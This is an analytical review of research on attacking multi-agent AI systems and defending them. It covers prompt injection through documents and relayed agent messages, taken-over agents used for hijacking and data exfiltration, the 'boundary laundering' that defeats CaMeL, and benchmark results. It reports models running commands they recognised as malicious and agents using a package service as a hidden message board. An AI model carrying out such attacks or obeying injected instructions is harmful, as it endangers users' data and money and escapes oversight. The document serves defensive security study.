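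The record also depends on which systems researchers choose to test. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had tested attacks on agents and released material such as code or prompts. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. They limit this finding to the studies they selected, and requiring public material may have excluded others. The finding fits the pattern in *Agents of Chaos*, which took only 4 of its 98 sources from its search dedicated to multi-agent attacks, although its other searches could also find such papers.

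The imbalance may exist partly because prompt injection is easier to test. A researcher can test it on a shipped product by sending the product an email or a document. Testing message tampering usually requires access to the inside of someone else's system, which the owner has little reason to grant. ROGUE-AI includes demonstrations on shipped products, so it has the same bias toward attacks that an outsider can try.

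Even the six multi-agent studies don't measure the same thing. A study by He and colleagues found that chains of agents were particularly vulnerable to altered messages, while another study in the review, MAMA, found that chains were among the structures that leaked the least personal data. Baek and colleagues explain that these results don't conflict, because the attackers had different powers and the studies measured different kinds of harm. More multi-agent studies would therefore not by themselves produce a reliable ranking of risks.

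Labels that name a single cause don't record the order of events. Suppose the mail agent passes on the hidden line in the false Harlow invoice and the payments agent sends the money. ROGUE-AI's labellers would probably choose "untrusted instruction", because the text came from an email. They might choose "unchecked authority" if they focused on the fact that nobody confirmed the payment, although their guide reserves that label for when no other cause applies. Neither label would show that the instruction passed through two honest agents before reaching the bank.

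The labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 cases of harm in the wild without seeing the original labels. The model matched the original labels in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the root cause. Errors of this size would not change the finding that most real harm had no attacker, but they could account for small differences between root causes.

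Missing logs are probably the most serious obstacle to settling whether attacks come through messages or agents. A company may notice a fraudulent payment and find the email that started it, but have no record of what its agents told each other in between. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, recommend that incident reports include messages between agents, the identity and permissions behind each action, and the person or agent that first requested it. They add that hostile text may exist in an agent's context only briefly, so investigators can't always recover it. An agent under an attacker's control could also alter the logs.

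The Hugging Face investigation was difficult even with good records. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. A small part of the relevant communication was still missing, and the investigators had so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Having the records did not stop the incident either. OpenAI writes that one of its teams observed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert connected unusual network activity to agents using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The people leading the response to the outage in July did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring its models' reasoning on these evaluations.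 The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The law will fill only part of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what to record about tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. An attacker who poisons a memory slowly could remain unnoticed until the early logs are gone. The Act's duty to report serious incidents also depends on harm, not on whether someone compromised an agent. An attacker's instruction could therefore pass through several agents and fail at the last one without anyone having to report it.

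## What tests show when one system is attacked at different points

Incident reports leave out most of what happens between the start of an attack and the damage. In an experiment, researchers can choose where the attack enters and record every message that follows. To learn whether messages or agents are the weaker point, they need to attack one system at several points and keep everything else the same.

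In the Harlow example, the attacker would try each time to get €18,400 paid to a false account. The attacker would alter the mail agent's summary in one set of trials, rewrite its instructions in another, and then try the hidden line in an email and the false entry in the supplier file. The three agents would keep the same models and tools throughout, and an attack would count as a success only if the money left the bank.

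The attacker's effort is harder to hold constant. If researchers try fifty versions of an email but only one forged message, they are mostly comparing how well they wrote the two texts. Each route therefore needs the same number of attempts and the same help in improving them. Even then, as with the interception studies, the results don't measure how hard it is to gain access.

Researchers should also run the single-agent comparison that Yang and colleagues propose, and repeat the test with other models and arrangements in case the result is specific to one system.

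### Eighteen models and a hidden command

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install a program that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. They delivered the instruction to install it in three ways. In the direct test, the user's prompt contained the instruction. In the document test, the user asked a harmless question, and the agent looked up a document that contained the instruction in white text on a white background. In the peer test, one agent read a poisoned document and called a second agent, which could run commands in a terminal.

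The paper has more than one version, and their results differ a lot. Some accounts still give the earlier figure of 82.4 percent for peer requests.

| Route | Vulnerable models, earlier version (% of 17) | Vulnerable models, later version (% of 18) | Successful pairs of model and prompt, later version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2 | 94.4 | 74 |
| Poisoned document | 52.9 | 83.3 | 58 |
| Peer agent | 82.4 | 100 | 81 |

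The number of models vulnerable to the direct attack rose from seven to 17 in the later version, probably because of the scoring. In that version, Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if any of them worked. The least effective prompt worked directly on only nine of the 18 models, which is much closer to the earlier result. The change in the models tested can't explain the rise, because the later version only drops one small Llama model and adds GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

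The last column of the table covers all 108 pairs of model and prompt for each route, so it is more informative than the headline figures. Peer requests still rank first, but their lead over the direct attack shrinks to seven percentage points and depends on the prompt. The six prompts paired each of two messages with three versions of the command. One message was hurried and replaced some letters with digits, and the other told the model to ignore what it knew.

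| Message | Command | Direct (models of 18) | Document (models of 18) | Peer (models of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Plain | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Hurried | Disguised as a system service | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Hurried | Compressed archive | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| "Ignore what you know" | Plain | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| "Ignore what you know" | Disguised as a system service | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| "Ignore what you know" | Compressed archive | 16 | 14 | 12 |

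Peer requests were the most successful route with four of the prompts and the least successful with the other two. An attacker who had tried only the last prompt would have concluded that models resist requests from other agents more than requests from users.

Changing the agents' tools could also reverse the order. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with a tool that could only check whether another computer responds. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three, because the models gave the tool an address followed by the attacker's command, and the computer ran both. In the peer test, the second agent picked out the address and ignored the rest, so the attack failed on all three. When they switched to a file-search tool with an option for running commands, the peer attack worked on all three again.

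Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents is the only relevant difference between the tests, but the second agent didn't always receive the same text as the agent in the direct test. In an example from the paper, the first agent passed on the command without the manipulative message around it. A model may be more likely to run a bare command than one that comes with orders in capital letters to run it immediately. The second agent's standing instructions also told it that other agents would call it to carry out operations, so obeying them was part of its job. A fairer test would send the same bare command once from a user and once from an agent.

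Nobody tampered with a message in transit in any of these tests. In the peer attack, one agent relayed an instruction to another, so encrypting and signing every message would not have changed the results. The study shows that the text agents send each other can carry an attack, but it provides no evidence about the security of the connection between them.

The study also supports the view that multi-agent systems are attacked through their agents. In the direct test, five models recognised that the command was malicious and ran it anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues call this "capability implies permission", meaning that a model treats having a tool as a reason to use it.

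An earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), also found that multi-agent systems could be less secure than their individual agents. Hostile web content made groups of GPT-4o agents run malicious code in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the orchestrator, even where the individual agents resisted prompt injection. Because the attack again began with outside content, this is better evidence that combining agents creates the weakness than that either messages or agents are the weaker point.

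### Three points of attack in one benchmark

An, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *ACIARENA*. Their benchmark has 1,356 test cases, each of which pairs an ordinary problem in mathematics, programming, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. They ran it on six existing multi-agent systems, including AutoGen, CAMEL and MetaGPT, with one malicious agent at a time.

The attacks enter at three points, which the researchers call attack surfaces:

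- Adversarial input is hostile text in an agent's instructions, memory or tool descriptions.
- A malicious agent has hostile text in its profile, the description of its role. This makes it a taken-over agent.
- Message poisoning replaces a message on its way from one agent to another, which makes it a tampered message.

Each attack has one of three goals. Hijacking makes the system do something the user didn't ask for, disruption stops it from doing its task, and exfiltration makes it reveal a secret such as a password or an access key.

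The researchers also used a similar process to refine the attacks. They wrote each goal by hand, and an automated process then produced variants and ran them on several systems. A language model scored each variant on how much harm it did and how closely it resembled normal text at that point of attack. The process kept the best variant and repeated these steps up to a fixed limit.

An and colleagues chart the results for each point of attack but describe them only in general terms. For hijacking and exfiltration, adversarial input had the highest success rate in most cases, and the malicious agent did slightly worse but was consistent across models. For disruption, the malicious agent often did better than adversarial input. Message poisoning varied most, since it almost always succeeded at disruption but was ineffective at exfiltration.

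The goals probably explain part of this. One of the poisoned messages says that a malicious user has been detected and tells the agents to refuse every instruction, so it works if the agents simply stop. One of the exfiltration attacks, by contrast, succeeds only if the user's access key appears in the system's final answer, so any later agent that leaves out the key defeats it. The scoring also differed, with a language model judging whether disruption had succeeded and most of the other cases requiring an exact string of text in the answer. In a small check, the model agreed with human judges 98 percent of the time, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

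The comparison is still imperfect because each point of attack had its own hostile texts. A persuasive speech written for a malicious agent and a false security alert written for a poisoned message differ in more than where they enter the system. The three models tested were also old. GPT-4o was the most capable, and An and colleagues say that cost prevented them from testing newer models such as GPT-5. But a reversal between goals within a single benchmark is strong evidence against a simple ranking.

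### Distance from the final answer

An and colleagues also studied whether an attack on an agent far from the final answer can still affect it. They combined the results for each system into a propagation vulnerability index:

PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣL) × ASRᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the smallest number of steps from malicious agent i to the final answer, and ASRᵢ is the attack success rate when that agent is malicious. The index averages these success rates, giving more weight to distant agents. Suppose attacks succeed 90 percent of the time from an agent one step away and 30 percent from an agent three steps away. The plain average is 60 percent, but the index is 45 percent because the attack weakens with distance. If the two rates were swapped, the index would be 75 percent.

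The index needs to be read alongside the plain average. A system in which every agent is equally dangerous has a high index because its success rates are high, even though distance makes no difference.

By this measure, CAMEL limited the spread of attacks. An and colleagues attribute this partly to its critic, an agent that reviews the others' work and communicates in only one direction. AgentVerse's critic exchanges many messages with the other agents. Attacks on AgentVerse succeeded less often than attacks on systems without a critic, but hostile content often still spread, so a critic in frequent contact with other agents can evidently pass on attacks as well as catch them.

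Hijacking succeeded 20.3 percent of the time on CAMEL, 48.1 percent on AgentVerse and 100 percent on MetaGPT. But CAMEL also did poorly at ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it solved only 14.4 percent of the programming problems, compared with 57.8 percent for AgentVerse. An and colleagues suggest that CAMEL often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason it failed at its normal work.

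Taking over the agent closest to the final answer often did the most harm. Two of the systems have an aggregator, which combines the other agents' answers into a final one. On mathematics problems, the aggregator was the most harmful agent to take over in 14 of the 18 combinations of system, model and goal. In the other four, all hijacking attacks, one of the agents that proposed answers did more harm. CAMEL did not show this pattern. With GPT-4o, its most harmful agent was the critic for hijacking, and for disruption it was the agent that rewrites the user's task in more detail at the start.

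An agent's role can matter as much as its position. In a separate test, An and colleagues kept the connections between agents fixed and changed only the agents' role descriptions, for instance from fact-checker to mathematician. An attack meant to block the whole group succeeded almost every time with one set of roles but was largely ineffective with another.

### The same request in thirteen arrangements

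*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) kept the point of attack fixed and changed the system. The attacker was always a malicious user who asked for something harmful, such as a phishing campaign or malware. The requests came from three existing benchmarks for web-browsing, coding and desktop-computer agents. The researchers compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements and tested up to six models.

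Microsoft Research's tests did not include this comparison. The table shows the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o agents carried out completely in six of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Web browsing (%) | Writing code (%) | Desktop use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
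| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists that all talk to each other | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

With four specialists, an orchestrator was the most dangerous choice for browsing and the least dangerous for writing code. Adding one executor to the orchestrator halved the attack success rate for browsing but raised it for code. In the coding tests, shared memory, which let every agent see the full history, raised the attack success rate from 17.5 to 23.8 percent when an orchestrator directed the specialists, but lowered it from 20.6 to 15.0 percent when the specialists talked to each other freely.

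Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend largely on how much of the request each agent sees. In the browsing tests with four specialists, each agent could perform only one kind of action, such as clicking or filling in forms. When an orchestrator directed them, each received only the instruction for the next step, which looks harmless by itself. When the specialists talked to each other directly, each could see the goal and refuse.

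The chain for writing code passed the work from a designer to a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. By the time the request reached the programmer, it looked like an ordinary specification. The share of requests refused at the planning stage fell from 84.4 percent with a single agent to 8.1 percent with the chain. Some later agents refused, but not enough to make up the difference.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately. Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The desktop benchmark had only 44 harmful requests, so the rise from 4.5 to 9.1 percent is a rise from two successes to four. A late spot-check of the scoring found discrepancies in 7 percent of the records it covered. The researchers corrected those, but similar errors may remain in the unchecked records. Chance or scoring errors could easily explain the difference between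 10 and 7 percent, but the jump from 10 to 38 percent in browsing is far too large for that.

The model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. In the browsing tests, using two specialists raised the attack success rate from 9 to 40 percent for Qwen3-VL and from 27 to 42 percent for Llama 70B. Attacks on GPT-5.4 never succeeded more than 3 percent of the time for browsing or 1.2 percent for code, in any arrangement. On the desktop, its rate ranged from 6.8 to 15.9 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for a single agent, a difference of only a few requests. Better training of individual agents therefore removed most of the effect in two of the three settings, which supports the view that combined failures depend on agents that are easy to deceive.

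In the browsing tests, GPT-4o with four specialists carried out three times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. It also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks, 97.6 percent compared with 92.9 percent, so a company can't use ordinary performance tests to find the problem.

Hagag and colleagues tested only attacks by a user, not altered messages, taken-over agents or hostile documents, so the results can't show whether messages or agents are the weaker point. But if the arrangement of agents can change the effect of the same request this much, a ranking measured in one arrangement may not hold in another. Chains of agents had already given conflicting results in the interception studies. In this study, a chain was the worst arrangement for code and in the middle for browsing.

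### How much each taken-over agent matters

An attacker who takes over agents also has to choose which ones. In *MASTRIKE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in simulated systems for banking, software engineering and customer relations. In each system, an orchestrator directs group coordinators, which direct specialists. The attacker could take over two agents, but not the one with the tool needed to do the harm, so the attack had to travel through messages.

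In one banking example, a customer's request to reset a password came from an unfamiliar device. The attacker controlled the agent that checks identity and the agent that checks devices, and both approved the request. A third agent, which the attacker didn't control, correctly warned of suspicious activity, but the agent in charge of account access reset the password anyway.

Xu and colleagues calculated each agent's Shapley value, a game-theory measure that divides credit for a group's result among its members. Here it is the average increase in the attack's success rate when the attacker takes over that agent, across every possible order of taking over the agents. Suppose the attack never succeeds without a taken-over agent, succeeds 10 percent of the time with either the identity checker or the device checker, and succeeds 80 percent of the time with both. Whichever agent is taken over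 first adds 10 percentage points and the other adds 70, so each has a Shapley value of 40 points. A second measure, the interaction index, is how much the two agents' combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. In this example it is 80 minus 20, or 60 points.

A few agents accounted for most of the attack's success, and most had almost no influence. The important agents also changed with the task. An agent that retrieves transactions was critical in attacks on payments but mattered little elsewhere. Combining two influential agents didn't always help the attacker much. When the attacker tried to leak personal data from the engineering system, the data engineer and the reliability engineer were both influential, but using them together added little to the attack's success.

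The attack that used these values had an average success rate of 55.6 percent on GPT-5.5, 51.0 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.8 percent on Claude Opus 4.7. These models are much newer than GPT-4o, so attacks through taken-over agents don't succeed only on old models. Success rates ranged from 66.7 to 100 percent in software engineering but only from 2.5 to 35 percent in customer relations. The agents also failed at many ordinary customer relations tasks, so the low rates there may partly reflect a lack of ability, as with CAMEL.

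On the same tasks, Xu and colleagues' version of Agent-in-the-Middle, which works through intercepted messages, failed every time on all three models. This isn't a fair comparison with their own attack on agents, because they designed the tasks so that an attack would need several agents to cooperate. Their attack chose its agents using the Shapley values and revised its texts after each failure using a diagnosis of what had blocked it. Agent-in-the-Middle also improved its texts through feedback, but it didn't choose agents this way or coordinate them. Attacking agents wasn't enough to succeed either, since three other methods that changed agents' prompts or profiles without this coordination averaged at most 1 percent success on Claude Opus 4.7.

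Xu and colleagues' method of estimating the Shapley values also blurs the difference between attacking messages and attacking agents. They replaced the outputs of the chosen agents with hostile ones and left the other agents alone. An attacker who intercepted everything the chosen agents sent could do the same. The receiving agents could not tell whether a sender had been taken over or its messages had been replaced, unless something outside the text, such as a signature, showed that the text had changed. The values therefore measure how much the system relies on each agent's reports, however an attacker falsifies them. Taking over an agent gives an attacker more than replacing its messages only if the attacker also uses the agent's tools, memory or access to other systems.

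### Whether any ranking survives

Neither messages nor agents are consistently more vulnerable across the models and arrangements that researchers have tested. The order of vulnerability changes with the wording of the prompt and the tool in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, and with the attacker's goal in An and colleagues' tests.

The largest gaps between attacks on messages and attacks on agents come from papers that introduce a new attack, and these papers disagree about which kind works better. Yan and colleagues' attack on messages easily beat one that used a malicious agent, while Xu and colleagues' attack on agents easily beat one on messages. In both cases, the researchers had put far more work into the attack that did better, so the gaps reflect that preparation more than the point of attack.

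The evidence is more consistent that the position of an attack matters, although no single position is always the worst. The success of He and colleagues' interceptions depended heavily on which agent they targeted. An and colleagues often found that the aggregator was the most harmful agent to take over, and Xu and colleagues found that a few agents held most of the influence. The company that pays Harlow would therefore learn more by asking which information the payments agent relies on than by asking whether a false account number would come from a forged message or a taken-over agent.

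## Does securing every agent secure the system?

A company might not have to choose between securing messages and securing agents if securing every agent also secured the group. The experiments so far don't show whether it would. When a group failed, at least one of its agents had usually been easy to fool, so a better agent might have stopped the attack. A fairer test needs agents whose resistance to hostile text doesn't depend on their judgement.

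In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a group of agents that all had the same defence, CaMeL. CaMeL is designed to guarantee that text from outside can't add actions to an agent's plan, but the group as a whole had no such guarantee.

### How CaMeL protects a single agent

Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. It is unrelated to CAMEL, the multi-agent framework that An and colleagues attacked. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the developer Simon Willison, which he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The proposal uses two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

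DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can edit them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore adds a third part, an interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model. The agent works in four steps:

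1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python, for example to fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it and send a reminder there.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see what they return.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the address, the quarantined model extracts it and returns it as a value.
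4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before a tool call, it can check this record against a security policy, such as a rule that emails may go only to trusted addresses, and ask the user if the address is unknown.

The first three steps give the agent control-flow integrity. An agent's control flow is which tools it calls and in what order. It has integrity if the agent can only follow a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

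The program can contain branches, so untrusted data may still influence which one the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner had prepared a step for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement got the agent to click through to an attacker's website while following its program exactly.

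Only the policies in the fourth step can stop attacks like this or the theft of Bob's document. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies in their experiments, because the choice would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Their findings therefore concern attacks that add new actions.

### From a database record to an instruction

Their main example has three agents. An orchestrator takes requests from the user, a database agent can look up records, and a notification agent can send emails and Slack messages. All three ran on GPT-5.2, each with its own CaMeL protection. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to also email the data to an outside address.

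The database agent's program made one query and returned the records. The orchestrator's program requested the records, had the quarantined model summarise them, and called the notification agent with an instruction to send "this summary" to Julie, followed by the summary. Neither planning model received the planted instruction, and both programs were the same as in a run without the attack.

The notification agent, however, treats whatever the orchestrator sends as a request from its user, so its planning model processed the summary, including the planted instruction, as part of a trusted request. The model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

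Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering: one agent treats data as untrusted, but another agent receives it and treats it as trusted. The relayed instruction in the Harlow example is one instance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a user allows an orchestrator only to read invoices. The orchestrator finds a payment request in one of them and passes it to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction.

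Protecting agents one at a time stops some attacks on groups of agents. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a public database table. When a user with access to private data asked a harmless question, the instruction made the database agent fetch employees' social security numbers and persuade the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The attack needs the database agent to make an extra query, which CaMeL, a defense for individual agents, doesn't allow.

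Peters-Gill and colleagues tried this attack five times on agents with CaMeL, and it failed every time. Five attempts are weak evidence, since Naik and colleagues needed 17 to 56 queries on average for each success against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL. The better reason to expect the attack to fail is that the database agent's program is fixed before the agent reads the table.

Naik and colleagues also found that a model that resists an attack can become vulnerable when it depends on a weaker model. Their attack never succeeded when Claude Sonnet 4 ran all the agents. When GPT-4.1-mini ran the sub-agents and Claude Sonnet 4 remained the orchestrator, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had reworded the hostile instruction, so the orchestrator did not detect it.

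### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the job-applicant failure can occur in more than one system. Their theorem covers agents arranged in a tree, where every agent except the top one has a single parent. A parent calls its sub-agents as tools, and each sub-agent treats its parent as its user.

The proof makes two assumptions about what agents can do:

- For each tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent use that tool and return the result.
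- For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes the agent use the first and then give the second an input that depends on the first one's result. Sub-agents count as tools, and the agent may use the same tool twice.

These assumptions are mild, because an agent that couldn't use one result to decide on the next request would be of little use. By the theorem, a group of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has it individually.

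The proof starts with the agent that has the untrusted tool. Since the group is a tree with at least two agents, this agent must have a sub-agent or a parent.

Suppose the agent has a sub-agent. By the second assumption, some instruction makes the agent use the tool and then send the sub-agent a request that depends on the result. The sub-agent then plans its actions from text that an attacker may have written. In the Harlow example, this would happen if the orchestrator read the inbox itself and copied part of an email into its instruction to the payments agent.

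If the agent has a parent, the untrusted text can come back to the agent in a later request. By the first assumption, the parent can get the agent to use the tool and report the result. By the second, the parent can then call the same agent again with a request that depends on that report. For example, the orchestrator could ask the mail agent to fetch an invoice and then ask it to write a reply to the text it returned. A line hidden in the invoice can't change the mail agent's plan when it first arrives as tool output, but it can when it comes back in a request from the agent's user, which here is the orchestrator.

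The theorem doesn't establish how often users give instructions that lead to this, or that the planning model will follow the hostile text. The model might disregard the text and leave out the extra action. But the group's security then depends on the model's judgement, a dependence CaMeL was supposed to remove.

The theorem also depends largely on its second assumption, which is close to saying that agents may put untrusted results into each other's instructions. This makes the theorem less surprising, but it also identifies the step that a defence has to prevent.

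### Separate fields for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the defence that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits each call to a sub-agent into two fields. The "message" field contains the instruction, which the sub-agent's planning model reads. The "variables" field contains named pieces of data, which the planning model can use by name in its program but can't read.

In the job-applicant example, the orchestrator would fill the first field with an instruction to send the attached summary to Julie, and the second with the summary. The notification agent's program would fetch the summary only when it ran. Julie might receive a summary containing a strange sentence, but no planning model would have read that sentence as an instruction.

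An orchestrator might still put data in the wrong field, so the interpreter enforces the separation. It blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each value's provenance when passing it to another agent, so that a later agent can apply a security policy to the value.

With this rule, only trusted text determines each agent's program. If we replace each call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's program, we get one large program for the whole group. That program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the group has control-flow integrity, although branch steering remains possible.

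This argument relies on the interpreter detecting every dependence on untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter misses some. It marks a variable when the program changes it, but a program can also reveal something by leaving a variable unchanged. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the problem. The flaw is probably hard to exploit, because the model that writes the program never reads the attacker's text.

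### 949 attacks on each of five models

The researchers built a benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, to measure how often boundary laundering happens. It is based on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo places hostile text where outside data would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. Fixed rules, rather than a model, then check whether the attack worked, for instance whether money moved.

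MultiAgentDojo divides the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. In the office workspace, for example, one agent handles email, another the calendar and a third the files. It pairs each ordinary task with each of the attacker's goals in the same setting, which gives 949 combinations: 560 for the office, 144 for the bank, 105 for Slack and 140 for travel. The researchers ran all of them on five models, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent, and then with multi-CaMeL.

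| Model | Attack success, undefended (%) | CaMeL on each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The difference between the two defences comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a single model, a difference this small could be chance. The true success rate could be as high as 0.4 percent even if none of 949 attempts succeeded. The transcripts are more informative than the rates, because Peters-Gill and colleagues found boundary laundering in every successful attack.

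In one of them, a user asked the system to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. Both sites contained an instruction to send a link to someone called Alice. The orchestrator, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied the full text of Dora's site into its request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent sent Alice the link before it sent Dora her feedback.

The matching transcript for multi-CaMeL is a weaker demonstration than it first seems. The attack failed, but the planning model had written the feedback, which was general praise for both websites, into its program before any agent opened them. The only thing the Slack agent received from either site was Dora's email address. The researchers describe the task as completed, although the feedback was not based on what the sites contained.

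### Why some undefended models did so well

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for about 94 percent of the successful attacks on undefended agents, so the 12.9 percent average doesn't describe a typical model. The other three had low rates for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8 percent of ordinary tasks, so it probably often couldn't do what the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associates AgentDojo with attacks.

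GPT-5.5 completed most of the ordinary tasks and resisted every attack without CaMeL, but that doesn't make it immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The contestants could adapt their attacks. They could also see the agent's whole conversation, which many real attackers can't.

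AgentDojo's attacks use stock wordings and don't adapt. *PI-Hunter* (2026) lists these wordings, one of which presents the hostile instruction as an important message from the user to the model. The text on Dora's website follows this wording closely. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for using fixed templates regardless of the situation.

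Nobody wrote these attacks to survive a summary and blend in with an orchestrator's request. That matters less when CaMeL protects a single agent, because the planning model doesn't read the hostile text. It matters more between agents, because once the text reaches a planning model as part of an instruction, the outcome depends on how convincing it is. A skilled attacker might therefore succeed more than 0.2 percent of the time against agents that each have CaMeL.

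### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. The table shows the share of MultiAgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks that each model completed without an attack.

| Model | Undefended (%) | CaMeL on each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
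| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Claude Fable 5's completion rates are lower because it refused some tasks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1 percent without a defence and 84.4 percent with either defence.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss from multi-CaMeL generally modest. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 lost a further 13.4 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro a further 15.5. Those are also the only two models on which multi-CaMeL stopped attacks that had got past CaMeL on each agent. The other three lost between 1 and 7.2 points with no measured benefit, so the case for using multi-CaMeL on them depends on its guarantee.

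Switching from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL reduced task completion less on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment. The five models completed an average of 79.5 percent of its tasks without a defense, 57.9 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 54.7 percent with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had removed 29 tasks because the data needed to answer them didn't exist.

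Most failures happened because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can take another step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. On AssetOpsBench, sub-agents sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for other machines or dates instead. The orchestrator's program then used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch.

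Some tasks suit this design poorly even with a very good planner. If a user asks an agent to follow a checklist that someone has emailed, the steps themselves are untrusted data. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, AgentDyn, that fixed tests make defences that ignore every third-party instruction look better than they are, although most such instructions are harmless and useful. A company that adopts a defence for its low attack success rate on AgentDojo could therefore lose more useful work than the benchmark shows.

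The failures may also make CaMeL look safer than it is. An attack can't reach a second agent if the first agent's program fails before calling it, and GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL on each agent as without it. Boundary laundering could become more common as models get better at working under CaMeL, unless they also become more sceptical.

### Whether the agents or the boundaries were the weakness

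Protecting each agent separately cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, or from about 610 attacks to about nine. Someone could cite this as evidence that individual agents are the weak point. If they are, a company should secure its agents first and may not need anything more.

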